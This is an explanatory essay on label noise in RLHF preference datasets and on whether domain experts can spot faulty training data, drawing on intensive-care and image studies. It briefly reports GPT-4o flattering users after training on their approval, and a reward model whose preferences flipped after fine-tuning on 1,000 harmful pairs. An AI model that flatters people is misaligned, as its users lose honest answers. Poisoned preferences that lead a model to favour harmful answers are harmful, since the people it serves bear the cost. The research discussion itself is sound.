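| SHP (Reddit comments, ranked by votes) | People | 47.77% | Cleanlab |

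These figures measure how often a model disagrees with the labels, so they depend on the model as well as the labels. None comes from people rereading the answers. The table's two figures for HH-RLHF differ by 14 points, although both teams examined the same collection.

The higher figure may be partly due to Pan and colleagues treating each answer separately. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 pairs that Xu and colleagues count, and their method scores single answers. Suppose an annotator sees two good recipes for lentil soup and slightly prefers the first. If a program splits the pair and labels the second recipe a bad answer, a sensible model's score will contradict that label, even though the annotator made no mistake. The SHP figure of 47.77% is also hard to take literally. Coin flips would contradict half of all labels even if every label were right, so the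 figure may mean only that the software could not identify which comments had won.

Other evidence suggests that the HH-RLHF figure is too high. If a random 39% of its labels were wrong, even a perfect judge of the answers would have an AUC of only about 0.61 when tested against them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.789 for a reward model trained on the subjective conversations in HH-RLHF, so random mistakes must be less common than 39%. This result does not limit how common mistakes that follow a pattern could be, because a reward model can learn to predict those too.

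### What happened when researchers reversed the labels

Xu and colleagues reversed all the suspicious labels, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, and trained one language model on the original labels and another on the reversed ones. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared each model's answers with those of a common baseline. For HH-RLHF, the model trained on the original labels won 51.0% of the comparisons and the one trained on the reversed labels won 55.7%. For TL;DR, the share rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could be chance in a test of about 4,000 questions.

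Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show that 25% of the labels were wrong. Suppose three quarters of annotators like cheerful answers and one quarter like plain ones. The reward model will learn to score cheerful answers higher, so the procedure will reverse the labels of the people who like plain ones. If the AI judge also likes cheerful answers, it will report an improvement even though nobody made an error.

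The procedure could even remove good labels. In OpenAI's summary project, a reward model that had learned to favor copied sentences would have given the copied summary a higher score whenever a careful labeler chose a well-written one instead. Reversing those labels would have made the data more consistent but the underlying problem worse. Confident learning had a similar weakness in the tobacco documents.

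### Error and honest disagreement

If annotators are asked which answer they prefer, they make a label error when they click the wrong button, choose without reading, or report a preference they don't have, but not when they have unusual taste.

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe annotation with a simple model in which a person either judges a pair carefully or chooses at random. Suppose that 70% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B, and that annotators are careful 80% of the time. A thousand labels will then divide like this:

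| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 560 | 240 |
| Careless | 100 | 100 |

A program that predicts the majority's choice will flag all 340 labels for B as noise, although 240 of them are honest, and it will miss the 100 careless labels for A. It will report 34% noise in data where 20% of the labels are careless.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method described above. They argue that carelessness is only part of the problem, because people also answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. The paper cites Philip Converse's 1964 study of political surveys, in which many people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Annotators may also understand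 the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical.

They suggest telling these apart by asking again after some time, in different words or with the answers in a different order. An annotator who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting probably has no real preference about it. But repeated questions won't expose an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because those answers will be consistent.

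Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers were skewed in a particular direction, so they did not cancel out. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the software estimates, because it is based on people's own inconsistency instead of a model's output. But these figures are not error rates, because removing people can tip a close vote even if everyone answered honestly, and the remaining annotators may have been wrong.

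In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the same annotator may begin to prefer different answers under sustained stress, perhaps ones that offer immediate emotional support. Suppose that annotators choose a soothing answer over a practical one 50% of the time normally and 70% of the time when stressed, and that they are stressed during half of their work. The soothing answer will then win 60% of comparisons. Collecting more labels would measure that 60% more precisely but wouldn't remove the bias. Checking whether annotators agree with each other won't help much either if they all work under the same conditions.

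Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare answers. If they are right, the error would be very hard to notice in a list of features, because a therapist who read that people prefer answers that acknowledge their feelings would probably find it plausible.

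### Specialists and crowd workers

If crowd workers are unreliable, developers could ask specialists to check their labels. No one seems to have directly compared subject specialists with crowd workers on the same preference data. The closest work is a small comparison by Ziegler and colleagues, in which two of the paper's authors relabeled 100 questions for each of two tasks. Each question asked for the best of four texts.

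| Who agreed | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The authors agreed with each other much more often than the freelance labelers did. The authors were experts in what the project was trying to measure, though not in fiction or editing. On summaries, the labelers agreed with each other somewhat more than with the authors. We would expect this if the labelers shared a habit, such as checking for copying, but the samples are too small to be sure.

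Even the authors disagreed on almost four questions in ten. If one author had graded the labelers against his or her own choices, many honest answers would have been marked wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues object to expert checking in general for this reason, and prefer to check whether each annotator's answers are consistent with each other. Another option is to mix in "golden questions", which have an almost certain answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this with workers on the survey platform Prolific in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Golden questions that looked like ordinary ones revealed the workers' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option.

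Checking works better when a mistake is a matter of fact. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out problems in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). These critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. They also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code. But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone and found about as many real bugs.

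This shows that some human feedback is wrong in the ordinary sense, because the reviewers had approved work containing mistakes that other people could confirm. It also shows that the reviewers needed specific help, which the critics gave by commenting on individual answers. Knowing that a reward model generally gives higher scores to clear, confident code wouldn't have helped a reviewer find which program had the bug.

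### How to turn preferences into readable features

The clinic's table had a column for each feature, but preference data is just text. Before an expert can review what a reward model might learn from it, someone has to work out which features distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Movva and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. **Find the differences.** A program converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to summarize its input and rebuild it from the summary, then describes each difference using 32 features. On average only four of them are active for any pair. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.
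2. **Name the features.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements are significantly correlated with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
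3. **Measure the preference.** For each feature, a regression estimates how much its presence changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for the answer's length.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. The table shows a few of the features they found, with the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
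| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind its refusal feature. In these pairs, one answer typically correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

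They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. On a standard safety test where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and the model did no worse on other subjects. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method, which uses a language model to propose general principles that explain the choices. When Movva and colleagues ran it on LMArena, none of its leading principles included a preference for unsafe answers.

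This is probably the most successful use of readable features on preference data, but it resembles the asthma case more than the cancer microbes. Most of the visitors who chose the unsafe answer presumably did prefer it, so their labels were accurate, but a developer would not want a model to follow those preferences. By the repair test, the objective was at fault, as it was when training on users' approval made GPT-4o flatter them. Reversing the labels was a practical way to change the objective.

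The labels behind the sustainability feature were reasonable, although the feature's name might suggest otherwise. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, sustainability was not relevant to what the users had asked. An environmental scientist who saw only the name might well reject a reward model that penalizes eco-friendly suggestions so heavily, or suspect the annotators of bias, but 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. A veto could still be useful, because a reward model may carry the dislike over to questions where sustainability matters. The right response would be to collect more examples of such questions and keep the existing labels.

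The preference against expressing uncertainty in HH-RLHF is similar. Annotators may have been right to reject evasive answers, but a model trained on their choices can learn never to admit doubt. A nurse would have good reason to object if that model gave medical advice.

### Which bad labels would stay hidden?

Careless labels would be almost impossible to detect because, like random errors in a risk curve, they weaken every preference without changing the order of the features.

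Factual mistakes would also be hard to detect. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as questions about mathematics and coding, partly because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. So their features would not have revealed most of the errors that OpenAI's critics found.

The features also cover some datasets much better than others. They account for 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, which has some of the most worrying noise estimates. A reviewer who approved every HH-RLHF feature would know little about why a reward model trained on that dataset prefers one answer to another.

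A small number of bad labels can matter a great deal if they all err in the same direction. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single subject area, and its preferences also reversed in seven other areas. A list of features might reveal a change that large after training, since the reward model would favor harmful answers almost everywhere. But in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, the 1,000 pairs would make up about 0.6% of the data, and a summary of the whole dataset could easily miss them.

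Some newer work examines the reward model itself, which may rely on features that a summary of the data leaves out. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders inside reward models and finds that unstable preferences come from relying too much on unstable features. The method can detect these cases and correct them without retraining. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model made of 20 specialized parts, each with a plain-language description. One part handles requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about stating in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred and letting people edit it.

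These methods could in principle let a nurse or an editor review a reward model, but nobody seems to have tested whether such people can find bad data this way. Movva and colleagues asked three outside readers to rate descriptions of 47 features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But the readers were machine learning researchers, and they were not asked whether anything was wrong with the data. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* also includes a check with human readers, but it tested whether the groupings of questions were coherent.

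## What do clinicians find when they rate a model's rules?

Researchers have tested domain experts more directly with hospital records than with preference data. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians to rate the rules that a model had learned about deaths in intensive care. The ratings helped expose two faults in MIMIC-II, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. Many people had had the chance to notice these faults, since the MIMIC datasets had over ten thousand citations on Google Scholar by the end of 2018.

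### From patient files to rules

The data covered 24,508 patients. The model had to predict who would die in hospital from 17 features, such as age, heart rate and blood tests. No clinician could read that many files, so the method boils them down to a short list of rules:

1. **Train boosted trees.** A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the patient over 75?". Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left.
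2. **Turn the trees into rules.** Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure under 80 and a coma score under 10". A patient either fits the rule or doesn't.
3. **Keep the useful rules.** A form of regression called LASSO gives unhelpful rules a weight of exactly zero. It cut about 2,000 rules to 126, each with three to five features.
4. **Ask clinicians to judge each group.** They see the typical values and ranges for patients who fit the rule, next to those for all patients. They rate the group's risk of death from 1 (much lower than average) to 5 (much higher), without seeing how many died.
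5. **Rank the groups twice**, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate.
6. **Investigate the largest gaps** between the two rankings.

In ordinary feature review, an expert who sees that risk jumps at age 67 can usually think of a reason for it. The fourth step deals with this weakness by having experts guess the risk before they see the data, so they can't adjust their guesses to fit. They also don't have to call any rule implausible, because comparing the rankings shows where they disagree with it.

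Fifteen hospital and intensive care clinicians were each paid $100 to rate all 126 rules. This took them 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Their judgement was generally good. When Gennatas and colleagues divided the rules into fifths by the clinicians' ratings, the actual death rate rose from each fifth to the next.

### The miscoded coma score

One of the largest gaps was for patients with very low coma scores. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives points for opening the eyes, speaking and moving, and the total runs from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully alert). The clinicians thought these patients were in great danger and ranked the group 43 places higher for risk than it ranked by death rate.

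Many of the patients were intubated, with a tube in the windpipe connecting them to a ventilator. Staff couldn't assess how responsive these patients were, and the dataset gave them the lowest possible score, which the team that publishes the data confirmed. The version of MIMIC-II that Gennatas and colleagues used had no feature for intubation, so they reconstructed the group from a later release, MIMIC-III. Among patients with a score below 8 who were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients. There were about five times as many intubated patients (6,493 against 1,236), so a very low score mostly meant that the patient was on a ventilator.

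As in the asthma case, the builders had no record of a treatment that affected the outcome, but here the coma scores were also false. Replacing them with "could not be assessed" would remove the misleading pattern, so this was a data fault by the repair test.

The dataset's publishers had briefly mentioned the convention in connection with another medical score, but most researchers had ignored it. Coma scores for intubated patients are still inconsistent. In MIMIC-IV, the next release, the speech part of the score is 1 for these patients, according to *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients*, so a patient who is wide awake but can't talk because of the tube can score 11 at most. *Interpreting traumatic brain injury severity* found that patients who arrived at emergency departments already intubated or sedated typically had the lowest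 value on all three parts.

*Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* describes the opposite convention, in which staff give a 15 to patients they can't assess but who seem neurologically intact. It adds that sedated patients may receive anything from 3 to 15, depending on who is caring for them. An intensive care nurse who has filled in these scores could probably explain the problem to a model's builder without seeing the model.

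### The filled-in oxygen values

The second fault was harder to see. One feature was the ratio of the oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs. The clinicians rated two groups with high ratios as low risk, but more of these patients had died than the ratings implied.

The oxygen ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and filling the gaps with the average gave each of them a value of 332.6. The two rules selected patients with ratios above roughly 342 and 337. They seemed to pick out people with good lungs, but because both cutoffs were just above the average, they also excluded everyone whose ratio was missing.

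That mattered because about 60% of the patients with a measured ratio were intubated, compared with about 6% of those without one. A ratio above 337 was therefore a sign that someone had taken the measurement, which made it much more likely that the patient was on a ventilator. Among patients above 337, 4.6% of those who were not intubated died, compared with 13% of those who were. If 60% were intubated, the overall death rate would be:

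0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% ≈ 9.6%

This is close to the 10% that Gennatas and colleagues report for one of the two groups. The clinicians were right about the lungs, since they would have expected about 4.6%.

An importance ranking would not have revealed this fault. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature in a model that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' ratings. A doctor who saw it at the top of the list would have been reassured, even though the first model used it largely to identify intubated patients.

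Rich Caruana, who worked on the pneumonia models, and Sarah Tan had already noticed that the missing oxygen values were not random and that filling them with the average could mislead a model. Gennatas and colleagues say that the two pointed this out to them, so the clinicians don't deserve all the credit for the discovery.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) later published a risk curve with the same fault in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*. Risk falls as the oxygen ratio rises, as it should, except for a sudden dip at about 323, the average in their version of the data. They explain that doctors often check a patient's oxygen by pinching a fingertip and watching the color return, and don't order the measurement if it returns quickly. The patients recorded at the average were therefore mostly healthy people with no measurement, and the model learned that a ratio of 323 was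 safe. A patient who really had that ratio would be in more danger than the model predicted.

Editing the curve would not help, because the healthy and the sick patients are at the same point on it. Two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other features did no better than the simpler method. Their estimates were still too low for healthy patients, and they distorted the curve over a wider range. Chen and colleagues recommend a separate code for missing values.

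### How many alarms pointed to bad data?

Gennatas and colleagues published the twelve most disputed rules, six on each side. Readers can use these rules to estimate the alarm's precision, which is the share of alarms that lead to a real data fault.

| Rules | Patients in the group | Clinicians' estimate of risk, compared with the data | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | Reduced coma score, heart rate not very high | Too high | Clinicians saw more danger than the data support |
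| 2, 5 | Over 73, otherwise in fairly good condition | Too high | Clinicians overrated the risk of old age |
| 6 | Very low coma score, fast heart rate | Too high | Miscoded coma score |
| 7, 8, 10, 11 | High levels of urea or bilirubin in the blood | Too low | Clinicians underrated these warning signs |
| 9, 12 | High oxygen ratio | Too low | Filled-in oxygen values |

Three of the twelve rules revealed data faults, a precision of 25%. The paper attributes most of the others to clinicians misjudging the risk.

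The 25% is probably a minimum. Rules 1, 3 and 4 also involve the coma score, and their groups include its lowest category, where the dataset had put the intubated patients. If the false scores explain those gaps too, the precision rises to six in twelve, or 50%.

The two rules about old age are also less clear than they look. In both groups the median oxygen ratio is exactly 332.6, the filled-in value. More than half of all patients had that value, so it must also have been the median for the whole dataset. The clinicians therefore saw a group of old people whose lungs looked ordinary. If Chen and colleagues are right about why the values were missing, doctors had probably judged many of these people to be breathing well. The clinicians may have overrated the danger partly because the display didn't show this. Counting these two rules as well would bring the precision to eight in twelve,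 or 67%, but nobody seems to have checked whether they should count.

Even at 25%, the alarm looks cheap. The ratings took clinicians about ten hours in total and cost $1,500, and investigating twelve rules led to two separate faults. The investigations also required people who could rebuild patient groups from another dataset, and the paper doesn't report how long that work took.

Twelve rules from one hospital are too few for a reliable rate. We also can't tell from them how many faults the method misses, because the researchers investigated only the rules with unusually large gaps. A fault that made the data agree with the clinicians would have gone unnoticed. Measuring how many faults are missed would require a known fault, as in experiments where reviewers see explanations of a deliberately flawed model.

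### Giving disputed rules less weight

The ratings can also change the model directly. In the simpler version of the method, the builders delete every rule whose gap exceeds some limit. In the other version they keep all the rules but make the disputed ones costly to use. The training program then looks for the rule weights c that minimize:

prediction error + λ × Σ (gap in rank ÷ spread of ratings) × |c|

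The sum runs over all the rules. A rule with a large gap gets a large penalty, which pushes its weight toward zero, and the penalty is larger still if the clinicians agreed with one another. The number λ sets how far the builders trust the clinicians over the data. When λ is zero, the clinicians' ratings have no effect on the model.

Gennatas and colleagues trained their models on 70% of MIMIC-II and tested them on three sets of patients. The first was the remaining 30%. The second had the same patients as MIMIC-II but used values from MIMIC-III, whose publishers had regenerated much of the data from the original records. The third had new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital had changed its record software.

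Deleting disputed rules made predictions worse on the first data set, but deleting only the most disputed rules improved them on the other two. Deleting too many made predictions worse on all three sets, including the newer data, where performance fell when only the 53 least disputed rules were left.

On the recoded data, models restricted to rules with small gaps reached their best performance after training on about 400 patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. This advantage disappeared when the training data also came from MIMIC-III.

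The first result makes λ hard to choose. Builders usually choose such settings by testing on held-back records, but here those records contain the same false coma scores. With enough data, a λ of zero will score best on that test, and the team would conclude that the clinicians' advice was useless. To see its value, the team would need to test on data from another period or, better, another hospital.

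The improvement on newer data is some evidence that clinicians can recognize patterns that won't last. It doesn't prove that the deleted rules came from bad data, since a rule can also fail later because treatments changed or because it was a fluke.

### Children coming off ventilators

Two newer trials improved accuracy, but neither reported finding corrupted data. The first was *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), in which Digitale, Franzon and colleagues trained a model to predict when a child in intensive care could safely come off a ventilator. They trained it on 940 intubations at one children's hospital and used 263 at a second hospital as an external test set. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules, typically in about 20 minutes.

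After the researchers deleted the three most disputed rules, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799 at the second hospital. In every thousand comparisons between a moment 12 hours before the tube was successfully removed and a randomly chosen other moment, the model scored the first one higher about seven more times than before. At the first hospital, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, which could be chance.

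The gain at the second hospital was statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter to patients. They had no spare dataset for deciding how many rules to delete, and 0.799 is the best result from the seven versions they tried. All seven did at least slightly better than the original model at the second hospital, so the evidence that deleting rules helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

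Digitale and colleagues examined the disputed rules and found no major problems in the data. They had already extensively cleaned the intubation records, whose times are often wrong, so there may have been no major problems left to find.

Their most disputed rule shows how false alarms can arise. It described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were somewhat less sedated than average. The clinicians ranked this group near the top for successful removal of the breathing tube, but it ranked last in the training data, with no successes. Digitale and colleagues suspect the clinicians misunderstood the 12 hours. A child whose doctors are ready to remove the tube after 12 hours is probably doing well, but the figure meant only that the child was still on the ventilator at that point. Deleting the rule was still reasonable, because the zero in the training data was misleading.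 The success rate for such children was 20% in the first hospital's test data and 40% at the second hospital.

The trial also had a problem that rating rules did not solve. Digitale and colleagues concede that their model mainly predicted when clinicians would choose to remove the tube, not whether the child could have managed without it. This objective misspecification affects every rule at once. Because the clinicians' own habits had produced the outcomes, a rule that described those habits well would tend to match their ratings.

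### Warnings of sudden deterioration

The second trial used ratings differently. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a system to warn intensive care staff when a patient's blood pressure or oxygen was about to fall dangerously. They trained it on second-by-second readings from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Three experts scored each of 389 rules from 1 (conflicts with clinical knowledge) to 3 (fits it well). After selection, a panel of 15 experts edited the conditions of the 180 remaining rules.

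Accuracy rose from an F1 of 0.52 to 0.56. F1 combines precision, here the share of alerts that a real event follows, with sensitivity, the share of events that the system warns about:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of sensitivity and precision. For example, when Wang and colleagues tested the finished system on American patients, it warned of 1,045 of 2,529 events, a sensitivity of 41%. Its precision was about 74%, which gives the reported F1 of 0.53.

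It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the experts' judgement of plausibility. According to the paper, a rule was dropped if it had an expert score of 1 and ranked in the lowest third for accuracy. That test could remove at most about 130 of the 389 rules, but 209 were removed. A computer search also readjusted the rules' thresholds after the experts had edited them, which could have raised the F1 by itself. The finished system also gave less notice on the American data, with a median warning 20 minutes before the event, compared with 30 minutes for the original model at its standard setting.

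The trial was a poor test of whether experts can find bad data. The reviewers knew that every rule was meant to signal danger, so their ratings were not blind estimates that could contradict the records. The team removed or edited the rules that reviewers disliked, and the paper describes no attempt to find out whether faulty data had produced them. If a broken sensor had produced one of the 209 missing rules, removing the rule would not have fixed the sensor.

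A smaller project suggests that experts can also accept rules too readily when they see a rule's conclusion first. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) describes seven learned rules for predicting unplanned medical visits from patients' diaries. Two oncologists who co-wrote the paper found six of them reasonable. One of those six raised an alert when a patient felt unwell and the diagnosis notes mentioned clip markers, the tiny tags that doctors leave in a tumor so they can find it again. A clip marker is unlikely to cause an emergency, though it might identify patients who are having a particular treatment. The link could also have been a coincidence, since only 40 patients had any unplanned visit. The oncologists proposed making the rule more precise by also requiring nausea, fatigue or pain.

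## Do people notice a fault that nobody has told them about?

Researchers measure how often reviewers miss a fault by planting one. They train a model to rely on something it shouldn't, show people how it makes its predictions, and count how many of them object. Early results were encouraging, but most later ones were not.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's color or pose.

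The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students. Eight were right, but it misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with the parts that had most influenced each prediction. After that, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

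The fault was fairly easy to find, since the ten photographs included both mistakes a snow detector would make, and almost half the students had thought of snow without any help. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people familiar with spurious correlations, which a zoologist might not be.

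For their other experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people more like domain experts. These were workers from an online marketplace for small tasks who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier, one trained on the original posts and one trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words from the posts. The original version did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on religious websites (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing explanations for a few posts, the workers were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world. In an older study that the researchers cite, people who looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the same posts did not notice the serious problems in the data.

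But the workers had both versions side by side, and the contrast is obvious if one relies on "Posting" and the other on words about religion. A hospital reviewing its only model has no clean version to compare it with.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that explanations had mostly revealed spurious signals that people already knew about or suspected. Their 2022 study tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They added one of three signals to training images: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern, or a blurred background. In one task, a model estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands, and the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

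To check whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model "spurious" if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the class associated with the signal, and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

They then asked 200 people to rate a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (would definitely not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). They told a randomly chosen group beforehand that there might be spurious signals. Each participant saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The first was a heat map. The second, *concept activation*, scores how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as floppy ears. The third, *training point ranking*, shows which training images most influenced a prediction. The table gives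 the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been told about the fault rated the spurious model 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for these people, because they did not conclusively reject the model. Among people who had been told, only those shown concept activation explanations rejected it.

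That conclusion may be too harsh for feature vetoes, which only need to start an investigation. A reviewer who hesitates might ask a question, and uninformed people did rate the spurious model a point lower than the normal one when they were shown heat maps or concept activation. With training point ranking, they gave both models a 3. The ratings are also a rough measure, because informed people without any explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which makes little sense.

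Prior knowledge matters because a heat map explains one image at a time and can't highlight a tag in an image that has none. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays have a tag, a reviewer who looks at heat maps for 20 random X-rays has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one with a tag. Concept activation depends even more on prior knowledge, because it gives no score for tags unless somebody thinks to test for them and collects images that have them.

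Heat maps showed blur poorly even when the researchers knew where to look. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the blurred area, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. For models that relied on blur, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.35.

### Heat maps that highlight a tag the model ignores

Adebayo and colleagues also checked for false alarms by making heat maps of tagged images for models that did not rely on the tag. The table shows how closely the maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

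| Heat map method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, whether the model used the tag made almost no difference to the maps. With the simplest method, the input gradient, the map was slightly closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would have had little basis for telling the faulty model from the sound one. Concept activation did not flag the tag when the model ignored it.

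A veto based on such a map differs from the usual false veto, because the tag has no useful link to the breed and removing it would not hurt the model's performance. But the veto does waste work, and if builders investigate several highlighted tags and find that the model was not using any of them, they may stop taking the reviewer's objections seriously.

### A spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a table of data, which is closer to what the clinic has than a set of photographs is. They used US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38. This closely resembles the filled-in oxygen values in the intensive care data, and it made predicted income jump at 38.

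Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model trained on it. Some had risk curves, and the others had SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The researchers asked a question about each affected feature, such as how age was related to income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the fault.

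| Fault in the data | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age of 38 filled in for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

In total, the participants noticed a fault in 11 of 44 chances (25%), even though the questions had directed them to the right features. A reviewer checking a long list without such questions might well do worse. The participants did better on two broader problems. Ten realized that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model.

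Some participants saw the evidence and explained it away. One noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw the real displays, and others saw displays with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged displays were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion about it and did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated its readiness low. One person looking at a real display accepted that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

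People with more machine learning experience read the displays more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. This is discouraging for a safeguard that relies on people without such experience, although the survey didn't test whether subject knowledge could make up for the lack of it.

### When a display gets in the way

Showing people how a model works can even make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomized experiments in which 3,800 people used models that predicted housing prices. The models worked identically, but only some participants could see how the predictions were calculated. People who could see inside a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting for a model's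 sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

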